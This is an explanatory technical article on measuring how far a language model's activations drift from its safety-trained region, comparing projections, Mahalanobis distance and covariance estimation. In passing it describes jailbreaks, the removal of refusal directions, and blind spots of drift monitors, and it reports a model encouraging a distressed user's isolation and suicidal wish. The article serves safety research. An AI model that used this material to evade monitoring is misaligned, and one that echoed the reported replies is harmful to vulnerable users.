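# Measuring How Far a Language Model's Activations Move from Its Safety-Trained Region

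## What a distance in activation space measures

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Companies train it further to turn it into a chat assistant, and part of this training teaches it to refuse dangerous requests and to respond carefully to people in distress. But some inputs, which researchers call jailbreaks, get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse, and some models behave well early in a conversation but badly many messages later.

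A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. One proposed explanation is that safety training may have shaped the model's behavior only around the activations that came up during that training. Its effects might then not extend to a conversation that produces very different activations. If that is right, it should be possible to measure how far a conversation's activations have moved from those in training, and perhaps to intervene before the model behaves unsafely.

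### From text to activations

A language model's software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is almost always a transformer, a network built from a stack of similar layers. It starts with one vector per token, called the embedding. Each layer takes its input from the sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs, then adds its own output to that sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. A token's activation at a given layer is the value of its residual stream at that point.

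Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's, and a small network called the MLP then works on each token separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. Leaving out some details, the update is

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

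The subscript $1{:}i$ indicates that the activation at token $i$ depends on context, because attention draws on every token up to and including $i$. The word "alone" therefore gets a different activation in the fortieth message than in the first, even though the model's weights (the learned numbers that define its layers) are identical. Here, "drift" means movement in activations that comes from changes in context while the weights stay fixed.

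Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so a conversation of 5,000 tokens yields 400,000 activations, each a vector with thousands of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no single coordinate has to mean anything by itself. A direction can carry meaning, as can an activation's position relative to other activations. Any claim that an activation is "far away" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the activation is far from.

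### What post-training changes

Before post-training, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then moves on to governors, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops. Post-training usually starts with example instructions and answers, then rewards the answers people prefer, and has recently added reinforcement learning on tasks whose solutions can be checked. Preference training was also an early method for making models harmless as well as helpful.

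All these stages use a chat template, a fixed format that puts markers around each message and labels it as coming from the system (the developer's instructions), the user or the assistant. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The markers are also tokens, so they have their own activations. Arditi and colleagues measure activations at the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, because the model is about to respond at that point.

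No post-training covers every situation. *Jailbroken* (2023) called the general argument "mismatched generalization". An input can fall outside the safety-training data and still be something the model learned to handle in pretraining. One example is a harmful request written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. The activation hypothesis adds a claim about what goes wrong inside the model. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) proposes a version of it for systems that compress a long context into a compact representation. Because the encoder learns only to preserve content, the model can still tell what the text is about, but the compressed vectors no longer activate its refusal directions strongly enough to trigger a refusal.

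Ordinary users can encounter a similar problem without attacking the model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The model might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that later updates improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50% in internal tests. These are observations of behavior, and drift is only one possible explanation. The 2026 updates address a different problem, the failure to connect a late request with earlier warning signs.

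### A region that has to be inferred

Nobody has observed a safety-trained region. Even with all of a model's safety data, a researcher could compute only a sample of the region's activations and would still have to decide where the region ends. Researchers therefore choose a sample of activations to represent the region, called a reference set, and they choose it in quite different ways.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) take as their reference point the model's default behavior as a helpful assistant, which they call the Assistant persona. Anthropic, where several of them work, interprets departure from this persona as departure from the safeguards that companies train in, according to its summary of the research. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) use the cluster formed by the activations of harmful prompts that a model refuses.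 The edge of this cluster is the "safety boundary", which they concede is "not directly measurable". In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) use the term in-distribution for situations like those in training. Since off-the-shelf models have already been trained on vast safety datasets, they train their own monitors on 85,164 labeled conversations and deliberately leave out certain kinds of failure. They therefore know what the training data covered, but only for the monitors, not for the assistant that the monitors check.

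These regions differ. A request for a pancake recipe belongs in the Assistant region but need not fall inside Gao and colleagues' boundary, which surrounds harmful requests that the model recognizes as harmful. Distance from that cluster is therefore a warning sign only when the request is harmful.

It is also unclear how much of any such region comes from safety training. When Lu and colleagues ran the same responses through the pretrained version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, they found nearly the same main dimensions of persona as in the post-trained version. Post-training seems to have moved the model along a scale that already existed. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar assistant direction and treats it only as a measuring scale, without claiming that it is the one true direction, which seems safer.

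The measuring tools come from two lines of work. One uses Mahalanobis distance to spot anomalous inputs from a network's internal activations, an approach Feng and colleagues trace to 2018 work by Lee and colleagues. The other grew quickly after Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. It led to the "persona vectors" of 2025, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, and then to the Assistant Axis. Later work showed that a single refusal direction is too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found distinct directions for different kinds.

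### From one conversation to one number

Lu and colleagues describe a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in emotional distress who grows attached to the model. Llama is cautious at first and describes its job as providing assistance, but later it claims it has never met anyone like this user. By turn 16, in Lambert's retelling, the user wants to give up talking to anyone else, and Llama welcomes the idea. It then endorses the user's wish to leave the world behind.

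To turn this into a drift score, the researcher runs the conversation through the model in its chat template and records activations. The researcher first has to choose a layer. Lu and colleagues use the middle layer for this measurement. Gao and colleagues, studying jailbreaks in a smaller model, saw the largest shifts in the low and middle layers, so the choice could easily change the size of the result.

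The distance also depends on which tokens the activations come from. Lu and colleagues average over the tokens of each reply, which gives one vector per turn, while Gao and colleagues use the last token of the input. An average over the reply includes whatever the model has just written, so if the reply at turn 16 is harmful, the score partly describes the harmful text itself. A reading at the last input token is taken before that reply exists. Neighboring tokens can also carry different information. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues that found a direction for harmfulness at the instruction and a separate one for refusal at the tokens just after it. Under some jailbreaks, the harmfulness signal remained while the refusal signal disappeared. A score read at the instruction would have missed the large change a few tokens later.

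The next step is to compare the turn with a reference set. Lu and colleagues had the model answer 240 questions in its default manner, once under each of four neutral system prompts and once with no system prompt, for a total of 1,200 responses. They also had it answer the same questions while playing 275 characters, from editor to ghost. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the model's average activation when playing characters to its average activation when answering in its default manner.

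The last decision is how to measure distance. Lu and colleagues project each turn's vector onto the axis, which gives one number per turn. In this conversation, the number falls slowly as the user becomes more isolated. Its value at turn 16, or its drop since the first turn, can serve as the drift score.

A projection discards variation in other directions. Even all the persona dimensions together explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations across 18,777 ordinary assistant responses, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the remainder probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. A distributional distance such as Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an activation is compared with the whole reference set, can pick up some of that remainder, but it may also react to a harmless change of subject or language. Feng and colleagues tested for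 this problem by translating 500 well-behaved conversations into Swahili. Lu and colleagues also call their own assumption that the Assistant persona corresponds to a linear direction "likely flawed".

### What a drift score could show

People who cite a falling score may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the context moved the activations, that the movement predicts unsafe behavior, or that the movement causes unsafe behavior.

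Any change of context moves a model's activations, so a measured movement is informative only when compared with others. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations in each of four domains, up to 15 turns long. Coding and writing conversations stayed in the Assistant's range, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI ended up much lower on the axis. Length alone can't explain that difference. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where it was before. The word "drift" may therefore be misleading, because it suggests a gradual movement away from a starting point, although in a worsening conversation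 each message also reflects the earlier ones.

Testing whether distance predicts unsafe behavior requires a measure of that behavior that doesn't come from the activations. The word "drift" doesn't always refer to activations. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports "persona drift" in long coding sessions across 23 models from 10 organizations, but it measures changes in what the models write, so its results don't show whether any activations left a reference region. Movement can also accompany safer behavior. For *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) the same harmful requests after conversations of different lengths and read the activation at the first generated token. With no prior conversation, most activations lay on the side associated with unsafe actions. After ten rounds of conversation, many had crossed to the safe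 side, and the agents behaved more safely. A score based only on distance from the starting point would have flagged this improvement as a danger.

Showing that the movement causes the harm is harder still, because the conversation could cause both. A despairing message may push the activations down the axis and separately draw out a reply that agrees with the despair. The score would then predict the harm, but correcting the activations would not prevent it. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher has to change the activations while keeping the text the same. Arditi and colleagues did this for refusal. When they erased the refusal direction, models complied with harmful requests, and when they added it, models refused harmless ones. That is good evidence that the direction controls refusal, but it does not establish that sixteen turns of sad conversation weaken the same direction,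 or that weakening it made Llama agree. Lu and colleagues come closer to that question by replaying the user's messages while holding the projection above a floor, which prevents the movement down the axis without changing the user's words.

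## Mathematical comparison of projections and distributional distances

A floor on the projection, like the one Lu and colleagues used, restricts movement along only one direction. A distributional distance covers every direction but has no sign, so it doesn't indicate whether an activation moved toward the Assistant persona or away from it. The formulas show why the projection and the distance can rank activations differently by how far they have drifted.

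### The formulas

Let $h$ be an activation, a column of $d$ numbers. In many models with 7 or 8 billion weights, $d$ is 4,096. Let $\mu$ be the average activation in the reference set. The inner product $a^\top b$ of two vectors $a$ and $b$ is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and the length of $a$ is $\|a\| = \sqrt{a^\top a}$.

To compute a projection, a researcher picks a direction $u$ of length 1 and takes

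$$p(h) = u^\top (h - \mu).$$

The result is a signed number that gives the position of $h$ along $u$ relative to the reference mean. Some researchers leave out $\mu$, which shifts every score by the same constant and does not change the ranking.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction). Small and large shifts in the same direction have the same cosine with the axis, so cosine is better suited to measuring the direction of an activation's shift than its size.

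Euclidean distance, $E(h) = \|h - \mu\|$, is straight-line distance. A unit of movement counts the same in every direction, including directions in which the reference set varies widely.

Mahalanobis distance corrects for that variation. It uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a $d \times d$ table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and, everywhere else, a measure of how two coordinates vary together. With $\Sigma^{-1}$ as the inverse of that matrix,

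$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

The formula is easier to read along the principal axes of the reference set, which are perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_d$ along which its variation is uncorrelated. If $s_i$ is the standard deviation along $v_i$, then

$$D(h)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left( \frac{v_i^\top (h-\mu)}{s_i} \right)^2.$$

So Mahalanobis distance combines projections, one per axis, each measured in standard deviations. *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes a detector for unusual text, starts from a similar decomposition into directions. Feng and colleagues point out that a larger $D$ always means a lower probability density when the reference set has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

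A contrastive score needs two reference sets. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, monitor a model while it writes its reply, and compare each activation with one set from benign instructions and another from malicious ones. Their score is

$$c(h) = D_{\text{ben}}(h)^2 - D_{\text{mal}}(h)^2,$$

where each distance uses the mean and covariance of its own class. A positive score means that the activation is closer to the malicious class. Squaring makes no difference to the ranking when there is only one distance, but it does when one distance is subtracted from another. An activation at distances 10 and 9 from the two classes scores 1 without squares and 19 with them, while one at distances 3 and 1 scores 2 and 8. The two versions rank these activations in opposite orders.

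### A worked example

This example uses a two-dimensional reference set with mean (0, 0), standard deviations of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and no correlation. The chosen axis is $u = (1, 0)$, and higher values along it represent more assistant-like behavior. The three new activations are A = (−6, 0), B = (0, 3) and C = (6, 0). The contrastive score also uses a malicious class with the same spread and mean (−6, 0).

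| Point | Projection | Cosine with axis | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (−6, 0) | −6 | −1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B = (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | −4 |
| C = (6, 0) | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 | −12 |

A has moved 6 units in a direction where the reference set has a standard deviation of 3, and B has moved 3 units in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.5. By Euclidean distance, A is twice as far out as B. Dividing each movement by the standard deviation gives Mahalanobis distances of 6 / 3 = 2 for A and 3 / 0.5 = 6 for B, so by that measure B is three times as far out as A.

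B's projection is 0, the same as the reference mean's, so B looks ordinary on this axis even though almost nothing in the reference set resembles it. A and C both have a Mahalanobis distance of 2, even though their projections are as different as they could be. The distance alone would not distinguish an unusually dutiful assistant at C from one halfway into another character at A.

The contrastive score uses the second class to separate A from C, but it does no better than the projection on B. B is 6 from the benign mean and about 6.3 from the malicious mean, so it counts as benign even though it is far from both. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by taking the smaller of the two distances and flagging any prompt for which even that is large. This rule would flag B but not A, which lies at the center of the malicious class, so *AdaptiveGuard* uses an ordinary classifier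 for known kinds of attack.

### What changes in thousands of dimensions

In a space with 4,096 dimensions, unlike in two, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows in a short derivation that the cosine between two random directions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, when $d$ is 4,096. For example, a cosine of 0.1 between a measured drift and a refusal direction would be more than six standard deviations above the mean for random directions, but only 1% of the drift's squared length would lie along the refusal direction. Reporting only one of these figures can make the same cosine seem impressive or negligible.

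The same arithmetic makes B's situation common. If an activation moves a long way in a direction unrelated to the axis, its projection typically changes by about 1/64 of that distance.

High dimension also complicates Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the reference set is Gaussian with a known covariance and 4096 coordinates. Each principal axis adds 1 to $D^2$ on average, so a typical member of the reference set has a distance of about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. Feng and colleagues report typical distances of 50 to 100 in their experiments, which is about the size expected for models with several thousand coordinates. The standard deviation around 64 is only about 0.7, so most of the reference set lies in a thin shell around the mean, and an activation exactly at the mean would be very unusual.

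If one activation moves six standard deviations along a single axis, as with B, and is otherwise typical, its Mahalanobis distance rises from 64 to about 64.3. That increase is well within the ordinary spread, so the distance would not reveal the shift in 4,096 dimensions, though it did in two. A projection onto that axis would show the full six standard deviations. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations on every axis, too small to notice on any of them, raises the distance to about 65.3, which is nearly twice that spread above normal. Mahalanobis distance is therefore good for detecting movement that is scattered over many directions or very large in a few. For a moderate movement in one known direction, a projection is much more sensitive.

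### Estimating the covariance

Researchers have to estimate the covariance matrix from the reference set. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, this symmetric matrix has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2, or about 8.4 million, free entries. A sample of $n$ activations can vary in at most $n - 1$ directions, so a set as large as Lu and colleagues' 1,200 default responses would leave at least 2,897 directions with an estimated variance of exactly zero. The matrix would then have no inverse, and computing $D$ would require dividing by zero.

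With more samples than dimensions, the estimated variances are no longer zero in any direction, but they can still be far from the true values. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are 8,000 samples, the number of benign instructions that Liu and colleagues use. Random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances along the principal axes will range from about 0.08 to 2.9. The squared distance divides by these estimates, so ordinary noise along the axis with estimated variance 0.08 counts about twelve times as much as it should.

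*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) shows that whitening a model's activations, which means rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance, can make false answers harder to detect. Whitening lowered the AUROC of the paper's best simple classifier from 0.952 to 0.790. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after whitening, so it carries the same risk.

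One remedy is shrinkage, which replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number. This adds $\lambda$ to the variance in every direction, so no variance is zero and the matrix has an inverse. Directions with variance much larger than $\lambda$ hardly change, but those with variance much smaller than $\lambda$ all end up with a variance of roughly $\lambda$, so shrinkage discards the differences among them.

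How much that matters depends on $\lambda$. In the worked example the variances are 9 and 0.25. With $\lambda = 1$ they become 10 and 1.25, and B is still further out than A, at a distance of 2.7 compared with 1.9. When $\lambda$ is above about 2.7, A is further out. Which of two conversations is measured as having drifted more can therefore depend on $\lambda$, which papers usually report in one line of an appendix.

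A value of $\lambda$ chosen for one model can't simply be reused for another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that the average variance per coordinate is about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. A $\lambda$ of 1 would erase nearly all the covariance structure in the first and have no noticeable effect in the second. The paper expresses $\lambda$ as a multiple of this average variance, which seems like the minimum any such study should report.

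The other common remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions first. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axes along which a data set varies most, and the researcher keeps only the top few. Liu and colleagues project activations into a smaller space and then apply shrinkage. The covariance matrix becomes small enough to estimate properly, but movement along the discarded axes no longer affects the score. In the worked example, fitting PCA to the reference cloud and keeping one component reduces B's distance from 6 to 0.

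That is a problem for an anomaly detector, because a small movement is most surprising in the directions where the reference set hardly varies. It happens with real activations too. In Lee and colleagues' data, the direction that separated true from false answers held under 3% of the total variance, although the two classes' means were 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along it. Reducing dimensions by variance gave an AUROC 0.13 lower than reducing them by relevance to the labels in one of their comparisons, but only 0.01 lower in another. So the share of variance kept is a poor guide to whether the loss is serious or trivial.

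### A few enormous coordinates

The variance in real activations is also spread very unevenly. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) examined four older language models with 768 coordinates each and found that between one and five "rogue" coordinates dominated both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Changing that large coordinate by 12% moves the activation a Euclidean distance of about 21, as far as changing all 767 others by 0.77 each.

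A single coordinate can also dominate cosine similarity. In the layer before that, two randomly chosen tokens had an average cosine of 0.98, and one coordinate accounted for more than 99% of it. The chance level of 0.016 is not a useful baseline here because it assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space.

Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The large coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the model's behavior, but they did correlate strongly with a token's absolute position and with punctuation. A raw distance used to measure drift could therefore grow over a conversation just because token position increases.

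Newer models have the same feature, now called "massive activations". Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, call it pervasive and trace it to a single input coordinate of one layer's MLP. When that coordinate passes a threshold, the MLP's output becomes enormous in a few places. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the jump happens at one layer, on the first token, and the residual stream then carries it through the later layers. Averaging over the reply alone, as Lu and colleagues do, excludes that first token, which an average over all tokens would include.

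The severity of this problem varies widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured a largest activation of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large middle-layer activations, one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, while models without them needed hundreds of components. A rule such as "keep enough components for 90% of the variance" might therefore keep two directions in one model and several hundred in another.

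Timkey and van Schijndel's fix is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines between words then agreed better with human judgments of similarity. Euclidean distance on standardized activations equals Mahalanobis distance with every off-diagonal entry of $\Sigma$ set to zero. It requires 4,096 variances instead of the 8.4 million distinct entries of the full $\Sigma$, so even a small reference set is enough to estimate them. It ignores correlations between coordinates, but it is a sensible middle option when data are scarce.

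### Difference of means and the best linear classifier

Both the Assistant Axis and the refusal direction of Arditi et al. are differences of means. For two groups with mean activations $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, the difference is $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. Projecting onto $\Delta\mu$ is one way to tell the groups apart, but it generally isn't the best, because it ignores how activations vary within each group.

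The classic alternative is Fisher's linear discriminant,

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1} \Delta\mu,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the groups, averaged over both in proportion to their size. This direction maximizes the variance between the groups relative to the variance within them. If both groups are Gaussian and share the same covariance, then no score of any kind has a higher AUROC, as Sadeghi and Becker note.

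The two directions coincide when $\Sigma_W$ is a multiple of the identity (the clouds are round). More generally, they coincide whenever $\Delta\mu$ lies along a principal axis of the clouds (is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_W$), because multiplying by $\Sigma_W^{-1}$ then changes only the vector's length. The worked example has this property, since the benign and malicious means differ only along the horizontal axis.

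If the difference of means tilts slightly to $\Delta\mu = (3, 1)$ while the standard deviations stay at 3 and 0.5, it points mostly along the horizontal axis, where both clouds are wide and overlap heavily. Fisher's direction is $(3/9,\ 1/0.25) = (0.33,\ 4)$, which is almost vertical and about 67 degrees from the difference of means. For Gaussian clouds, projecting on the difference of means gives an AUROC of 0.78, and projecting on Fisher's direction gives 0.94.

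Real activations show a similar but smaller gap. Averaged over three models and three data sets, Lee and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.834 from the raw difference of means and 0.920 from Fisher's discriminant with a shrunken covariance. Detection still depended mostly on the difference of means. When they removed that direction from the activations, the AUROC fell to 0.499, which is chance level.

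*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which studied how models represent true and false statements, explains the purpose of the covariance correction. If an unrelated feature varies a lot in the data and its direction isn't perpendicular to the truth direction, it adds noise to the projection. The correction tilts the measuring direction away from that feature. But the paper applies it only when the covariance of the data to be classified is known, for instance because the new data come from the same distribution as the old. Under drift, by definition, the new data come from a different distribution. A correction estimated on short, neutral questions could tilt the direction toward a feature that stays constant in those questions but varies a lot in a long conversation, which is a reason to keep the plain difference of means alongside it.

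The corrected direction is also a poor choice for changing a model's behavior. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous family of directions, from Fisher's discriminant with a little shrinkage to the difference of means. They compared how well each direction detected truthfulness or sentiment with how well it steered the model when added to the activations as the model ran. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that steered best was at least as close to the difference of means as the direction that detected best. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), Fisher's direction steered better than the raw difference of means in only 2 of 21 settings. Using a good drift detector's vector to correct the drift may therefore make the correction less effective.

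### The inner product is a choice

All of these formulas except Mahalanobis distance and Fisher's discriminant depend on the ordinary inner product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that nothing in a model's training singles out this inner product. The probability of the next token $y$ is proportional to $\exp(h^\top g_y)$, where $h$ is the final activation and $g_y$ is a learned vector for that token. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing every $g_y$ with $A g_y$ and $h$ with $(A^{-1})^\top h$ leaves each product $h^\top g_y$ unchanged, and therefore every probability too. But the replacement can greatly change the lengths of the activations and the angles between them.

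This point is stronger than Elhage and colleagues' point about rotating the residual stream, because it allows stretching, whereas rotations preserve lengths and angles. Multiplying the vertical coordinate in the worked example by 6 moves B to (0, 18) and makes the reference cloud round. The Euclidean distances of A, B and C change from 6, 3 and 6 to 6, 18 and 6, so B is now further out than A. The Mahalanobis distances are still 2, 6 and 2, because the covariance stretches along with the points.

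*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) works out which common quantities remain well defined under which changes of coordinates. Computing a difference of means requires no inner product. A cosine requires one, and a distance also requires a fixed scale. Projecting onto a difference of means requires an inner product because the vector is then used both as a displacement and to measure other points. When the coordinates change by $A$, a displacement between two points becomes $A\,\Delta\mu$, but a vector $w$ used for measuring must become $(A^{-1})^\top w$ to keep the scores the same. Fisher's direction transforms in this second way, so its scores are invariant, as is Mahalanobis distance. Both lose this invariance when a researcher adds $\lambda I$ to the covariance matrix or keeps only the top principal components, since both steps rely on the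 ordinary inner product. The advantage is mostly theoretical, because the unregularized versions behave badly with limited data.

Park and colleagues proposed replacing the ordinary inner product with a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman, have perpendicular directions. More than one inner product meets this requirement, and for their experiments they chose the one defined by the inverse covariance of the token vectors $g_y$. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this choice makes nearly everything perpendicular. Its experiments found the same right angles between joy and sadness, which should be opposites, between categories made of random objects, and when the token vectors came from an untrained model. These results weaken the evidence for this particular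 inner product without supporting the ordinary one.

The problem is somewhat smaller in practice. Park and colleagues' proof concerns the model's final step, whereas researchers studying drift usually read a middle layer. Before each later layer uses the residual stream, a normalization step rescales it by its overall size, so arbitrarily stretching the activations at a middle layer would change what the model computes. Yao and colleagues also accept that the geometry of one trained model is a fact about that model. A company that monitors a single deployed model can therefore use whichever distance works. Someone who claims that drift has a certain geometry in language models in general would have to show that the result holds across separately trained models.

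### Half-spaces and closed regions

A researcher turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold, which implies a shape for the reference region. With a projection, the rule "acceptable if $p(h) \geq t$" divides the space along a flat boundary. Everything on one side is acceptable, however far from the boundary, and this region is called a half-space. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes the boundary of its difference-of-means classifier as a plane. In the worked example, activations at (600, 0) and (0, 600) would both pass.

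With Mahalanobis distance, the rule "acceptable if $D(h) \leq r$" encloses an ellipsoid, a stretched ball around the reference mean. At $r = 3$, the ellipse in the example extends 9 units to either side of the mean and 1.5 units above and below it, so the rule rejects B and accepts A and C. A projection threshold of −3 rejects A and accepts B and C. No projection threshold on this axis rejects both A and B without also rejecting the reference mean, and no Mahalanobis threshold separates A from C. Rejecting any point that fails either rule gives the intended answer for all three.

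The contrastive score can produce either shape. If the two classes share a covariance matrix, the squared terms in $h$ cancel and leave

$$c(h) = 2\,(\mu_{\text{mal}} - \mu_{\text{ben}})^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + \text{constant}.$$

This is a projection onto Fisher's direction, up to scale, so the boundary is flat even though the score consists of two distributional distances. That is why B went undetected in the example. Liu and colleagues estimate a separate covariance for each class, which generally makes the boundary curved. If the malicious class is narrower than the benign class in every direction, the boundary encloses the malicious class, and everything far away counts as benign. Yang and colleagues' rule instead encloses each class in its own ellipsoid and treats everything outside both as unfamiliar.

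The right shape for a safety-trained region has to be determined empirically. A half-space may be adequate if the failures that matter all lie in one direction, but Feng and colleagues found some that lie in other directions. When they plotted the first principal components of a monitor's activations, ordinary conversations fell mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Extremely sycophantic replies and attempts to control the user fell along the same line, but insecure code and lies about failed function calls lay well away from it.

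## How studies define the reference region

The examples a researcher fits a boundary to matter more than the boundary's shape. Lu and colleagues fit theirs to a model's ordinary replies, and Gao and colleagues to refused harmful requests. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) compares a harmful answer with ordinary harmless ones. Other studies use text-only inputs, for models that also accept images, or a monitor's known training data. The choice can reverse the meaning of a score. A large distance from one of these sets is a warning sign, but from another it suggests that the model still recognizes a request as harmful.

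### The default assistant

Lu and colleagues built their region separately for three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up the list of 275 roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, which also wrote five system prompts for each role and a shared list of 240 questions. The questions are meant to bring out character. For example, a diplomatic character and an acerbic one would answer differently when asked how they view people who take credit for others' work. Pairing each prompt with each question gives 1,200 responses per role, or 330,000 in all.

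A model told to play a pirate doesn't always do it, so Lu and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judge how far each response took on its role. In "fully role-playing" responses, the model never mentions being an AI. In "somewhat role-playing" responses, it still identifies as an AI but shows some attributes of the role. Lu and colleagues discarded all other responses. For each role, they kept each of the two kinds only if it had at least ten responses. One role could therefore produce two averages, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".

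To get these averages, they took the mean activation over all the response tokens. The Assistant Axis at a given layer is then

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_r,$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average over the default responses, $\bar{h}_r$ is the fully role-playing average for role $r$, and $R$ is the number of roles that have one. Both sides of the subtraction use the same 240 questions, so the subject matter should largely cancel. Each role has equal weight, so a role with ten usable responses counts as much as one with 1,200.

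Subtracting one average from another always gives a direction, even if that direction is unimportant. To check the axis, Lu and colleagues ran PCA on the role averages and compared it with the first component, the direction in which the roles vary most. The cosine between the two was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. That is far higher than chance would produce in thousands of dimensions, but the two directions still differ considerably. At a cosine of 0.71, only about half of the axis's squared length lies along the first component.

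The roles seem to differ most in how much they resemble the assistant, and the default assistant's position is better evidence for this. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the two most extreme roles, the default average was within 0.03 of one end of the first component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end on the other nine leading components. The roles near it on the first component include evaluator, reviewer and consultant, and those at the far end include bard, ghost and leviathan.

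Some of that may come from how Lu and colleagues sorted the responses. They appear to have put both kinds of average into the PCA, since it had between 377 and 463 inputs from only 275 roles. At least 102 roles must have contributed both, and the judge had separated the two according to whether the model still called itself an AI. That split adds variation in the direction of interest. A second run, which used 240 character traits and no such split, is reassuring because its main component also ran from traits expected of an assistant, such as calm and conscientious, to traits such as flippant and bitter.

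The pattern failed in one model, Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier release in the same family as Llama 3.3, where the default average did not fall at one end of the first component. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of means for new models, because it points toward the default assistant by construction. But this method would produce an axis even in a model whose personas did not follow the pattern.

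### Where the Assistant region ends

Defining a region requires a boundary along the axis. Lu and colleagues projected 912,000 responses onto the axis and tested the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections as the minimum allowed value. They chose the 25th because, in their capping experiments, it best balanced reducing harmful replies with preserving performance on ordinary tasks.

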